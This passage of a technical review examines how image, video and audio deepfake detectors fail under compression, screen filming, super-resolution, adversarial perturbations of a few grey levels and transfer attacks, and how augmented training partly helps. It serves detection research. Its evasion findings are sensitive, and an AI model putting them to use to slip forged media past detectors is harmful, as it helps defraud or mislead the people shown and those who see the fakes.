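| Capsule-Forensics | 71.3 | 70.4 | 62.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 81.6 | 73.0 | 66.9 |

Moiré removal lowered detector performance by a further 6.1 points on average, ranging from 1.5 points for the best version to 8.6 for the worst. The paper's headline figure of 17.2% is the gap between the worst version and the untouched originals, so about half of it comes from the filming.

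Tariq and colleagues suggest that the software wipes out traces of manipulation along with the pattern. As described earlier, processing every clip alike can't add evidence, so such cleaning can help only by making the clip look more like the detector's training data. It helped in a few cases, and the best version raised the XceptionNet detector from 72.8 to 76.9. Tools made for video also gave mixed results. One raised the AltFreezing detector from 84.4 to 92.9, and another lowered it to 74.7. General-purpose deblurring did worst, leaving the eleven detectors at an average of about 57.

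Moiré patterns added by software had less consistent effects. The 21.4-point drop the paper reports was for MAT, a detector that attends to several parts of the face at once. The other two detectors in that test did better on one kind of artificial moiré than on clean clips.

Two detectors did implausibly well on clips that had been filmed from a screen and then heavily compressed. They classified about 99% correctly, compared with 80% and 87.5% for clips that had only been compressed. The paper does not explain the difference. Genuine and fake clips may have come to differ in some way unrelated to manipulation, so these results are not good evidence that filming a screen helps detectors.

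Strong blur lowered MAT's score from 87.0 to 57.7, while mild sharpening raised it to 98.2, presumably because sharpening exaggerates the fine traces that blur removes. An adversary has no reason to sharpen a fake to evade MAT, but might do so to evade another model.

The experiment resembles the re-recording test on speech, for which Müller and colleagues reported results for genuine and fake clips separately at a fixed threshold. Nobody seems to have published equivalent results for video filmed from a screen.

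### Altering only the fakes

*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025), by Pirogov and Artemev of the identity-verification company Sumsub, comes closer to an adversary's position because they altered only the fakes, not the genuine pictures. Despite the title, they made the fakes themselves, using two popular tools, SimSwap and Inswapper, to swap faces in photographs from three public collections. This produced more than 500,000 images, on which they tested six open detectors published between 2019 and 2023.

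The alterations were JPEG compression, shrinking to at most 128 pixels, and enhancement with GPEN, a network built to restore old photographs. These are the AUCs for SimSwap fakes.

| Detector | Unaltered | Shrunk | JPEG, quality 75 | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBI | 95.5 | 38.6 | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| MAT | 79.7 | 83.0 | 88.1 | 76.3 |
| CADDM | 78.2 | 62.7 | 67.9 | 59.8 |
| RECCE | 56.7 | 38.2 | 52.2 | 69.4 |
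| M2TR | 55.3 | 63.1 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| XceptionNet | 51.7 | 62.9 | 54.9 | 20.2 |

Shrinking an image blurs away the seams that SBI is trained to detect. SBI's AUC was 38.6, meaning it usually scored a shrunken fake lower than a genuine photograph.

SBI has the highest AUC on unaltered fakes but one of the lowest when an adversary can choose among the four columns. MAT then has the highest, at 76.3, but its results vary widely among the three collections that make up its overall figures. Shrinking the fakes lowered its AUC from 98.8 to 35.4 on a set of 13,000 everyday photographs and raised it from 49.0 to 89.6 on a set of celebrity portraits.

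Several detectors did better on degraded fakes. Pirogov and Artemev note that MAT and XceptionNet improved as JPEG compression got heavier, and they think these detectors were scoring all compressed images as fake. That would improve their results in this test, because only the fakes were compressed, but it would cause false alarms on a platform that compresses every upload.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarizes this benchmark as showing that simple quality changes defeat most open detectors. That is roughly right if the adversary can choose the change, but no single change defeated most of them. Three of the six detectors improved on shrunken fakes, and three were close to chance even on unaltered footage.

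#### Super-resolution

Super-resolution uses a trained network to enlarge a picture and fill in plausible detail. Face-swap tools often produce small, slightly soft faces, so people use super-resolution to make fakes look better, and may not be thinking about detectors at all.

*Adversarial Magnification to Deceive Deepfake Detection through Super Resolution* (2024) applied super resolution only to the fakes in FaceForensics++ and reported miss rates for a ResNet50, a common image network.

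| Kind of fake | Missed before | Missed after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSwap | 6.4% | 21.1% | 99.1 | 95.6 |
| Face2Face | 5.0% | 14.4% | 98.9 | 97.6 |
| Deepfakes | 5.5% | 6.9% | 99.2 | 98.9 |

The detector missed more than three times as many FaceSwap fakes as before, while its false-alarm rate stayed at 2% to 3% because the genuine pictures hadn't changed. Its AUC was still high, at 95.6, so papers that report only AUC can make this kind of loss look trivial.

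In the follow-up paper *Exploring Strengths and Weaknesses of Super-Resolution Attack in Deepfake Detection*, Coccomini, Caldelli and colleagues (2024) found that super-resolution makes detectors flag many genuine images as fake. They also found that it hides the traces of face manipulation but not those of wholly synthetic images, possibly because the enlarging network leaves marks that resemble a generator's.

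*Do Deepfake Detectors Work in Reality?* (2025) collected 847 still images from eight free face-swapping sites. Detectors that had AUCs above 92 on academic datasets scored as low as 53 on these images. To test one possible cause, the researchers applied super-resolution to FaceForensics++, and AUCs fell from above 90 to about 70. The paper doesn't state whether the genuine frames were also processed. If only the fakes were, the drop measures evasion, but if both were, it also reflects genuine frames that came to look synthetic. Most of the researchers work at Scam.ai, a company that, like Sumsub, has a commercial interest in the weakness of free detectors.

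Both 2025 studies used still images, and deepfake video may be harder to detect. *Fit for Purpose* (2025) found that most detectors did much worse on video than on images when tested on real political deepfakes.

### False alarms on genuine footage

Degrading both genuine and fake clips and counting the errors on each separately shows most clearly how poor quality affects people whose videos are real. *Practical Deepfake Detection* (Chuming, Wu and Hong, 2021) did this with 1,000 genuine FaceForensics++ videos and 1,000 face swaps made from them. The detector was the winner of Meta's deepfake detection challenge, a group of seven large image networks that had not been trained on FaceForensics++.

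They reduced the resolution (240p is 240 pixels high), lowered the bitrate, raised the compression setting CRF, and added datamoshing, a glitch effect in which only the moving parts of the picture update. CRF goes up to 51, and FaceForensics++ uses 40 for heavy compression.

| Change | Genuine videos flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| 240p | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| 240p, 0.5 megabits per second | 8.7% | 12.7% |
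| CRF 40 | 8.6% | 26.8% |
| CRF 50 | 3.3% | 73.8% |
| 240p, CRF 50 | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| 240p, CRF 50, datamoshing | 44.4% | 31.0% |

Compression at CRF 50 alone lowered the detector's scores, so it flagged fewer genuine videos and missed almost three quarters of the fakes. When the video was also low-resolution, scores for genuine clips rose, and the detector flagged nearly a third of them. The effect of compression on this detector therefore depended on the video's resolution.

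The test condition closest to an ordinary slow connection is 240p at half a megabit per second, which is within the range YouTube gives for that picture size. In that condition, the detector flagged slightly fewer genuine videos than at full quality. Chuming and colleagues describe lower resolution with lower bitrate as natural corruption, and the sequence with high CRF and datamoshing as artificial. Their evidence for false alarms comes from the extreme conditions. People do receive video that bad, particularly after several rounds of forwarding, but the study doesn't support the broader claim that any low-bandwidth video gets flagged.

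They attribute the pattern to training. The winning detector was trained on noise, blur, resizing and colour changes, and it handled similar damage well, but its training included nothing like extreme compression.

#### President Bongo's address

In late 2018 Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, went into hospital and stayed out of public view for months. On New Year's Day 2019 the government released a video of him addressing the nation. Many people thought it was a deepfake, and a week later members of the military attempted a coup. The video was genuine, and the detectors people ran on it at the time classified it as real.

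Chuming and colleagues' detector scored the video 0.0119, where 1 means certainly fake. They then reduced the video to 240p and re-encoded it at CRF 50 to imitate what someone in Gabon with a poor connection might have seen. The score rose to 0.565, just above the threshold for calling it fake.

This is one clip, and its score crossed the threshold only narrowly. The suspicion in 2019 also came from the president's absence and his odd appearance on screen, not from a detector. But the experiment shows how a detector could have made things worse. A journalist in Libreville checking a forwarded copy might have got "fake" while a colleague in Paris checking the original file got "genuine", and both could have published in good faith.

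#### Who pays for the error

Fakes are rare among all the videos people send, so false alarms affect many more people than misses do. If 100 of every 100,000 clips are fake, a hypothetical but plausible proportion, the error rates above for undamaged video mean that the detector catches about 96 fakes and flags about 11,100 genuine clips. At 240p and CRF 50, it catches about 59 fakes and flags about 31,500 genuine clips. The number of genuine clips flagged for each fake caught rises from about 116 to about 537.

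The extra false alarms affect people with slow networks or old phones, and anyone whose only copy of a recording has been forwarded through a dozen chats. If a detector wrongly flags a genuine video of police violence filmed on a cheap phone, anyone disputing the video gains an expert-sounding reason to dismiss it. Pirogov and Artemev point out that picture quality in identity checks varies with the customer's connection and camera, so customers with worse cameras are more likely to lose access to their accounts.

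The same paper reports that on FairFace, a collection of photographs chosen for a balance of ethnicities and ages, MAT had an AUC of 90.1 without any degradation, so it generally scored fakes higher than genuine pictures. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, its accuracy was 50.3% and its F1 score 66.8%. With equal numbers of genuine and fake pictures, those two figures imply that it flagged about 99% of the genuine ones as fake.

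A higher threshold for poor-quality clips would falsely flag fewer honest users, but it would also help an adversary who degrades a fake on purpose. Even without a higher threshold, the winning detector missed 74% of fakes at CRF 50 and full resolution. A third answer, "too degraded to judge", seems to handle both groups better, as long as readers don't take it as a mild form of "fake".

Chuming and colleagues also worry that low-quality fakes would get past automatic filters and reach viewers on slow connections, who are less familiar with the idea of deepfakes and see the picture too poorly to notice anything wrong.

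### Does the soundtrack help?

Chuming and colleagues removed the audio from their clips before testing, and none of the other tests in this section uses sound. A detector that also analyzed the audio of Bongo's address would have had evidence unaffected by the 240p resolution.

Detectors that combine audio and video can use traces of synthesis in the sound, traces of manipulation in the picture, and the agreement between the two, such as whether the lips close on a "p" or "b". Some designs score each of these separately and merge the scores at the end, which makes them easier to reason about. Others merge the internal features earlier, and the network learns how much weight to give each.

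Suppose a system scores a face swap with a cloned voice 0.9 for sound, 0.4 for the picture and 0.8 for mismatch. It can combine the scores by taking the average or the highest, and it flags the clip if the result is 0.55 or above.

| Rule | Fake with its sound | Same fake, sound removed | Genuine clip on a bad line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available scores | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Highest available score | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

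Removing the sound leaves only the picture score, because the mismatch score compares the lips with the audio. Both rules then miss the fake. Filling in a neutral 0.5 for each missing score doesn't help catch it (the average is 0.47). The genuine clip in the last column scores 0.3 for sound, 0.2 for the picture and 0.7 for mismatch, which is high because a poor connection has delayed the audio. Averaging lets the clip through, but the rule that uses the highest score flags it.

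An adversary can't always mute a clip without defeating its purpose. If the picture is genuine and only the voice is cloned, muting removes the forgery itself. Adding noise is more realistic in that case, as long as the words stay intelligible. A face swap meant to show somebody in a compromising place still works without sound.

Timing between voice and lips is also more fragile than its reputation as the most reliable cue suggests. A detector can use it only when the mouth and voice are both clear enough at the same moment, so damage to either the video or the audio is enough to make it unusable.

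POI-Forensics, a detector from 2022, compares the face and voice in a clip with genuine recordings of the person supposedly shown, so it doesn't need training examples of the forgery method. With heavy noise on both audio and video, its AUC was about 74%, which is well above chance but too low to rely on. Because both streams were degraded, this result doesn't show how much clean audio would compensate for degraded video.

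AV-Deepfake1M++, a 2025 collection of about two million clips, also degrades both picture and sound in ways common in online video. It does so regardless of which stream was forged. If a test independently ruins the sound in half its clips and the picture in half, both are ruined in a quarter of clips, so a detector that needs only one good stream still has one in the other 75%. If only the voice is forged, half the clips keep the evidence. An adversary who knows that only the voice is cloned would degrade the sound every time and leave the picture intact, so the detector would have no evidence to use.

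A test of that adversary has to degrade only the fakes' sound and leave the picture unchanged, then degrade only the picture and leave the sound unchanged. It also needs genuine clips with one bad stream, because many real video calls have muffled audio and a sharp picture.

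## How much more does an adversary gain by searching?

Researchers chose the degradations in the last two sections in advance, such as MP3 compression at a certain bitrate or playback through a particular loudspeaker and microphone. An adversary who can run the detector, or a good imitation of it, can instead search for the change that most lowers a fake's score, and that change may be too small to see or hear. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Searching helps most when the adversary knows the detector well and the altered file reaches it without further changes. The gain shrinks when either condition fails, but it seldom disappears in the experiments below.

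### Why a rare error in noise implies a close one

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected the errors that a search finds to the errors that random noise causes. Treat an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and suppose a classifier gets it right. Now add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number, many times over, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

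d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. It is negative when μ is less than one half, so the distance is positive.

The formula holds because only the component of the noise pointing straight at the boundary can cause an error. The other components move the image parallel to the boundary. The component toward the boundary follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, and an error occurs when it exceeds d.

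With an error rate of 1% and noise of σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original. The typical length of the noise is σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noisy copy lies about 39 from the original, roughly 170 times as far as the nearest error. Almost all of the noise's length is in directions that make no difference to the classifier, while a search can put the whole change in the one direction that does.

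A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.0006 of its range. That is 0.15 of a grey level (one step on the 0-to-255 scale that ordinary image and video files use).

As a detector's error rate in noise falls, the distance to its nearest error grows only slowly. These are the distances for noise of 0.1 and a flat decision boundary.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
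|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

If a detector's error rate on randomly noisy copies falls ten-thousandfold, from one in a hundred to one in a million, an adversary needs a change only about twice as large to fool it.

Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and his co-authors used a search to estimate the nearest error for several image classifiers, most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. Individual images can be far from it. One classifier mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.25. The search found one at 0.19, but it also found a different wrong answer at 0.024.

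For a boundary of any shape, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of them, and a flat boundary is the best case. This is a form of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. The five models that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so making them much harder to fool on noisy images would require reducing their errors in random noise to almost nothing.

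The theorem applies only to images that already contain noise, and it doesn't cover codecs or re-recording. Compressing noisy images can make a classifier less accurate even without an adversary. One classifier trained on noisy photographs got 57% of very noisy test images right when the researchers added the noise in memory, but got 10% right on the public version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEGs.

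### One grey level

Cakiroglu and colleagues built CivicBench to measure how a search affects detectors of political video. They gave the same 1,350 prompts to eight openly available video generators, producing 10,800 clips of invented politicians in settings such as speeches and press briefings. Because the politicians don't exist, the team can publish the clips. The 2,632 genuine clips come mostly from the White House, the US State Department, the US Senate, the Kremlin and recordings of demonstrations.

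The team set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the genuine clips. They then searched for changes that would make fakes pass as genuine or get genuine clips flagged as fake, altering any value by at most one, two or four grey levels. Two of the search methods used full knowledge of the detector. A third used only its scores and had 1,000 tries per clip at each limit.

They attacked only fakes that the detector had already flagged, so the share of all fakes still flagged after the attack is the share flagged before it times the share of attacked fakes that stayed flagged. For the team's own detector, Tau-Anchor, at two grey levels, that is 77.9% × 85.8%, or 66.8%.

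Six of the detectors compared were published designs with no special protection against such changes. Others were built to resist them, including one from *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024). That detector puts a simple classifier on top of an image network already trained to withstand small changes. The table gives the percentage of clips flagged.

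| Detector | Fakes, unaltered | Fakes, 1 level | Fakes, 2 levels | Fakes, 4 levels | Genuine, framed at 1 level | Genuine, framed at 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP probe | 36.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| STREAM | 30.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| STREAM-MV | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 76.8 | 81.2 |
| MV-MobileNet | 8.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 34.8 | 56.5 |
| Mavali and colleagues, best version | 39.4 | 33.9 | 28.9 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 62.3 |
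| Tau-Anchor | 77.9 | 73.1 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 12.4 | 22.2 |

The two published detectors missing from the table, ReStraV and D3, flagged no fakes and nearly every genuine clip at one grey level.

After a change of one grey level, none of the six published detectors flagged more than 4.5% of fakes. The attack accounts for only part of that failure, because the detectors had flagged just 0.9% to 36.4% of the fakes before anyone altered them. They were trained on a general collection of generated video and did poorly on political scenes. MV-MobileNet, the detector at 4.5%, still flagged about half of the few fakes it had caught before. The CLIP probe's fall from 36.4% to zero is a better measure of the search's effect. Poor initial performance doesn't complicate the results for framing, in which the adversary makes genuine clips look fake. Four detectors that had flagged about one genuine clip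 in twenty flagged nearly all of the attacked ones.

These changes are nearly invisible. The peak signal-to-noise ratio measures, in decibels, how closely an altered picture matches its original, and higher values mean a closer match. The median for successful evasions was 51 decibels with changes of one grey level and 37 with changes of four. Viewers would notice that a video was a phone recording of a television and might question it, but they wouldn't question a change of one grey level.

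#### How many grey levels can a clip withstand?

A clip keeps its label as long as its margin from the threshold exceeds the adversary's reach. On CivicBench, the reach grew almost in proportion to the size of the permitted change, so dividing a clip's margin by its reach at one grey level gives a rough estimate of how many grey levels of change the clip can withstand. A fake with a margin of 0.30 and a reach of 0.05 per level should stay flagged for changes of up to about six levels.

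For STREAM, which reads the compressed video stream, the median was 0.08 grey levels, less than the smallest change that a file can store. For detectors built on an image network trained to resist attack, the median was between 5.3 and 8.4 grey levels. A measurement at one grey level predicted the share of clips that would change label at four levels to within 11 percentage points, which could greatly reduce the computation needed for testing.

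#### Motion vectors

STREAM-MV and MV-MobileNet hold up somewhat better in the table, but detectors of their type can look more robust than they are because the usual search methods don't work on them. A video codec stores most frames as changes from an earlier frame. For each block of pixels, it records a motion vector, the offset to the best-matching block in the earlier frame. These two detectors use only motion vectors. The usual search methods calculate which tiny change in each pixel would lower the score, and they can't do that through a codec because the best match jumps from one block to another instead of changing smoothly.

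Yet the best match is often only slightly better than the runner-up. The codec compares blocks by the average difference between their pixels. If no pixel in either frame changes by more than ε grey levels, that average can change by at most 2ε, so the gap between the best match and the runner-up can shrink by at most 4ε. When ε is one grey level, a motion vector is certain to stay the same only if the gap is above four. The median gap was 0.34 in genuine clips and 0.15 in generated ones, and only 11% and 5% of blocks, respectively, were certain to keep their motion vectors. The team therefore also searched through the real codec by trial and error, and the results in the table include those searches.

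#### How much of Tau-Anchor's result is the method?

Tau-Anchor starts from an image network that other researchers had trained on attacked images. It trains the network's last layers further on altered fakes and altered genuine clips, with a penalty that pushes the fakes nearest the threshold further above it. The further training matters most, since a simple classifier on the same network without this training flagged only 18% of unaltered fakes. The penalty matters less, although Tau-Anchor lost 9.3 percentage points more of the attacked fakes at four grey levels without it. At one and two grey levels, an ordinary form of adversarial training on the same network matched Tau-Anchor.

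The 66.8% is an average across generators. At two grey levels, Tau-Anchor kept 99.6% of the fakes from SANA-Video but 40.1% of those from LTX-Video. Its performance also depends on the training collection. The table's results come from a version trained on AIGVDBench, which shares some generators with CivicBench. A version trained on GenVidBench instead flagged 29.9% of unaltered CivicBench fakes, fewer than the CLIP probe (38.1%) or STREAM (35.2%) trained the same way. With detection that low on unaltered fakes, resistance to searched changes is of little use to an operator.

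Tau-Anchor's false alarm rate rose from 8% before framing to 14% at two grey levels. The simple classifier on the same network was even harder to frame, with a false alarm rate of 10% at four grey levels, but this was partly because it flagged very few inputs, whether real or fake.

### Searching without the detector

Outsiders normally can't inspect a commercial detector. An adversary can still find a change that fools a similar detector and hope it also fools the commercial one, an approach researchers call transfer. Mavali and colleagues tested transfer on four detectors of AI-generated images, using three image collections and changes of up to eight grey levels. The most effective of their five search methods reduced the average AUC from 0.875 to about zero.

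A result of zero means the detector ranked every fake image as more likely to be genuine than every genuine image. The paper defines an attack as making fakes look genuine and genuine images look fake. If this test altered both kinds of image, the zero reflects both effects, and an adversary who altered only fakes would gain less.

All four detectors were also trained on the same collection of images. If the stand-in models were too, the attacks would have transferred more easily than those of an outsider who had to guess at a company's training data. The test on HIVE, a commercial detector, is therefore more informative. HIVE's average AUC dropped from 0.989 to 0.766, a serious loss but still well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The company confirmed the finding after the researchers reported it.

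CivicBench's third search method represents an adversary between these two cases, who can submit clips and read the scores but can't see the model. This method got a deepfake of a senator past STREAM with a change of one grey level.

### Does the change survive an upload?

Compressing and resizing an image on upload could easily erase a change of one or two grey levels. Mavali and colleagues simulated severe processing by blurring each image, halving its size, saving it as a low-quality JPEG and adding noise. These are the average AUCs of the four detectors.

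| | No processing | After severe processing |
|---|---|---|
| No searched change | 0.875 | 0.666 |
| Strongest searched change | about 0 | 0.282 |

Processing undid part of the attack, raising AUC from zero to 0.282, but it also harmed the detectors by itself. For this set of detectors, severe processing alone lowered AUC by 0.21 compared with the unprocessed, unaltered images, and the search lowered it by another 0.38, nearly twice as much.

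Results for video are similar for mild compression and more encouraging for defenders under heavier processing. Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded the altered clips that had evaded detection, using H.264 at its default quality, and 74% of the evasions against STREAM and 84% of those against Tau-Anchor still worked. The STREAM figure slightly overstates the effect of the search, because re-encoding alone changed the label of 19% of the same fakes. When they also shrank the clips to 360 pixels high, as a platform might, the survival rates fell to 45% for STREAM and 14% for Tau-Anchor.

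An adversary who knows how the platform processes clips can include that processing in the search. CivicBench tested this with the score-only method, allowing 1,000 attempts per clip. The method still framed 38% of genuine clips against STREAM at four grey levels. Against Tau-Anchor, it hid none of the 34 fakes and framed only clips that the processing alone had already pushed over the threshold. This was one fairly weak search on a few dozen clips, so a better one might succeed.

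Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, gave the adversary more help, with a search that used knowledge of the detector and accounted for simulated resizing, compression and screenshots at every step. They limited the changes to a horizontal band covering 22% of the picture, where meme captions often go, and allowed changes of up to 16 grey levels within it. The fakes were still images from one generator, Stable Diffusion, and the results come mainly from a detector built on CLIP, an image network trained on captioned pictures.

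| Setting | AUC | Fakes missed | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.996 | 5.5% | 0.970 |
| One change used on every fake | 0.923 | 34.5% | 0.825 |
| A separate change for each fake | 0.705 | 78.0% | 0.885 |

The last accuracy can't be right. The test set had equal numbers of genuine and fake images, so a detector that misses 78% of the fakes gets at most 61% of images right, even with no false alarms. On a balanced set, an accuracy of 0.885 would also require an AUC of at least 0.77, but the table gives 0.705. The other two rows are consistent, so the accuracy is probably wrong, and the AUC and miss rate may well be correct.

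A second set of results in the same paper, for the same detector and band, gives an AUC of 0.938 and a miss rate of 35.6% after the attack. The type of attack isn't specified, but the numbers are close to those for the single shared change. The safest reading is that a pattern computed once and reused hides about a third of the fakes from this detector, and that a pattern made for each image may hide more than twice as many. Patterns made for each image hide more fakes for the same reason that choosing the worst degradation for each clip does more harm than applying the worst single degradation to every clip.

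### Sound

Ordinary alterations already harm speech detectors so much that searching can add less further damage. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained twelve detectors, six that use the raw waveform and six that use spectrograms, on three speech collections and tested them on five. The table shows their average AUCs after ordinary changes. Quantisation here means rounding each sample to a coarser scale.

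| Change | Waveform detectors | Spectrogram detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Quantisation | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The averages start low because the detectors did poorly on one collection, ASVspoof 5, even when it was unaltered (0.58 for the waveform group and 0.62 for the other). The averages also hide exceptions, such as one waveform detector that did better on filtered speech (0.91) than on the originals (0.83).

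Uddin and his co-authors also tried four kinds of computed change on the same detectors. Two of them look for the smallest change that fools the detector, and they left the waveform group with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.55, about the same as random noise did. The other two look for the most damaging change of a fixed size, and they lowered the waveform group to 0.35 and 0.09 and the spectrogram group to about 0.35. Noise usually makes genuine and fake clips harder to tell apart, which moves the AUC toward 0.5, whereas a search can push it below 0.5, so that the detector ranks most fake clips as more genuine than the real ones.

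Uddin and colleagues also checked how similar the altered audio was to the original, using two computed measures rather than listeners. They checked only one setting for each kind of change. For pitch and noise, that setting was among the mildest, a shift of one semitone and noise at 0.001 of full amplitude, while the detection tests went up to twelve semitones and fifty times as much noise. Some of the damage in the table therefore comes from changes that a fraudster couldn't use, because a cloned voice an octave too high wouldn't pass for the real speaker.

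### What holds the adversary back?

A fake has to convince people as well as pass the detector. If the search changes the image by only a grey level, people are almost certain not to notice. This is less clear for Budhkar's band, which allows changes of up to about 6% of the brightness range. The team judged its visibility by looking at examples rather than by testing viewers.

Ordinary degradation may also help a fake fool people. In the experiment by Rössler and colleagues described earlier, heavy compression made both viewers and detectors less accurate. But those viewers knew they were judging whether each picture was fake. Someone who receives a blurry video from a supposed colleague may become suspicious because it is blurry, and low resolution can make genuine footage look fake, as it did in the six-fingered freeze-frame of Netanyahu.

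Framing is also weak because the adversary has to circulate an altered copy of a genuine speech, and the original is often still on an official website. Anyone who finds the original can run the detector on it instead.

#### Searching against the wrong detector

Access to the target detector limits both how many tries an adversary gets and how well a stand-in detector can imitate the target. Practising on a poor imitation can mislead the adversary, as a team at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea found in ImageCLEF 2026, a contest with one track for making fake speech and another for detecting it. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes both of the team's entries. The team built six small detectors to choose among its fakes.

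Those detectors had an AUC of 0.659 on clips that the team had picked by hand from four speech generators. An earlier set, made with one generator and a little added reverberation, looked much easier to detect, at 0.868. The contest's detectors did not show the same pattern.

| Entry | AUC, team's own detectors | Evasion, other teams' detectors | Evasion, organisers' detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
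| Hand-picked clips | 0.659 | 56.9% | 38.1% |
| Clips with reverberation | 0.868 | 61.4% | 56.2% |

The entry with reverberation won the track. The reverberation may not explain the win, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because the two sets also used different generators. Either way, a search guided by their own detectors would have discarded the better entry. Transfer worked much better for Mavali's adversary, perhaps because it practised on models more similar to the target.

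#### Processing leaves traces

An adversary who processes only the fakes gives them a common feature that a detector can learn. When the same team ran a median filter, which replaces each sample with the middle value of its neighbours, over their hardest set of fakes, the AUC of one of their small detectors rose from 0.634 to about 0.999. Changes of speed, resampling and high-frequency noise also made the fakes easier to catch.

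The team's conclusion that post-processing eliminates evasion goes too far. Their detector was a simple classifier on hand-designed features, and it was apparently trained on fakes that had been through the same filter, so it could learn the traces the filter leaves. A detector not trained on filtered fakes lacks that advantage, and most detectors in Uddin's tests got worse on filtered speech. The contest result also weakens the conclusion, since the entry that had been through an extra processing step evaded the official detectors best. Still, a change that evades detectors today can help identify fakes once a defender collects examples of it, and an adversary who reuses one change on many fakes supplies those examples.

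The paper's figures don't support its further claim that clearer fakes are easier to detect. If that were true, it would limit adversaries, who want their fakes to be clear. A set with a word error rate (the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong) of 1.64% had an AUC of about 0.66, while a set with a rate of 3.02% had an AUC of about 0.82, so the clearer set was harder to detect. Among the team's other candidate sets, the AUC does fall as the word error rate rises, but only from 0.663 to 0.634. Five sets are too few to settle the question, particularly when one of them doesn't fit the trend in the others.

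Looking for traces of processing can cause false alarms on genuine recordings. The team's training clips all had 16,000 samples per second, so they guessed that any contest file at another rate was a fake that somebody had forgotten to convert, and they flagged all 1,440 such files (12.5% of the test set). Their entry caught all of the other teams' fakes, but it also flagged 11.25% of a held-out set of genuine recordings. They suspect that the rule caused many of those false alarms but couldn't check because the organisers hadn't released the answers.

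## Does training on degraded media repair the loss?

Training on degraded media repairs part of the loss. In the experiments below, it added between about two and fifteen points of AUC on degraded pictures. It helped less with kinds of degradation missing from the training, and it made detectors worse on one collection of good-quality video. There is little evidence that it protects against an adversary who searches for the most damaging change.

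### How augmentation works

Augmentation changes the training data but not the detector's design. At each step, the training program draws a small batch of labelled clips. It randomly chooses which degradations to apply to each clip, in what order and how strongly, and leaves some clips untouched. The detector scores the clips, and the program adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring its scores closer to the labels. Over several hundred thousand clips, cues that vanish under compression do very little to improve the scores, so the network learns to rely more on cues that survive it.

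Genuine clips and fakes have to go through the same random process, or the network will treat poor quality as proof of fakery.

Training on degraded media lowers a detector's average error over the degradations that the developer samples. Suppose there are 20 of them, equally common, and the trained detector misses 10% of fakes under 19 of them and 90% under the last. Its average miss rate is 14%, but an adversary who finds the last one gets 90% of fakes past the detector. Further training counts errors on that degradation in proportion to its share of the samples. It doesn't count errors on degradations missing from the list, so any improvement on those has to carry over from similar ones.

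### The Practical Manipulation Model

*Practical Manipulation Model for Robust Deepfake Detection* (Hopf and Timofte, 2025) tests this approach on face swaps. Its detectors are trained on genuine FaceForensics++ faces and, instead of real deepfakes, on self-blended pseudo-fakes like those SBI uses. The training program then applies blur, resizing, several kinds of noise, JPEG compression at qualities from 10 to 95, changes of brightness or contrast, and pasted text or pictures, each with its own probability and in random order. Some of the noise is extremely strong, with a standard deviation of 80 to 100 on the 0-to-255 scale.

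Results depend heavily on how the training media are degraded. On one test collection, a degradation recipe borrowed from research on enlarging photographs gave an AUC of 80.9, while the study's own recipe reached 93.2.

They added their method to three existing detectors, including LAA (Localized Artifact Attention), a strong detector of high-quality fakes. These are the AUCs before and after. DFDC, from Meta's detection challenge, and DFDC preview, an earlier and smaller release, both contain a lot of poor-quality video. Celeb-DF v2 is mostly good quality.

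| Network | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC | DFDC preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 95.4 → 91.5 | 71.7 → 75.2 | 86.9 → 93.2 |
| EfficientNet | 93.2 → 89.3 | 72.4 → 78.8 | 86.2 → 87.9 |
| Xception | 82.9 → 80.2 | 70.5 → 76.9 | 81.9 → 84.7 |

All three networks got worse on the good-quality collection. LAA ranked 8.5% of pairs wrongly there, up from 4.6%. Hopf and Timofte used the DFDC preview to choose among versions of their method and kept the full DFDC for the final test, so the DFDC column is the better measure of the gain.

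They also measured the effect of the degradations alone. On the DFDC preview, their own run of LAA had an AUC of 84.1 on the original images and 76.5 on degraded copies. Adding only the degradations to its training raised the AUCs to 92.0 and 91.4. The rest of the method, including new blending techniques and traces of real image generators, added about one more point on the originals and half a point on the degraded copies.

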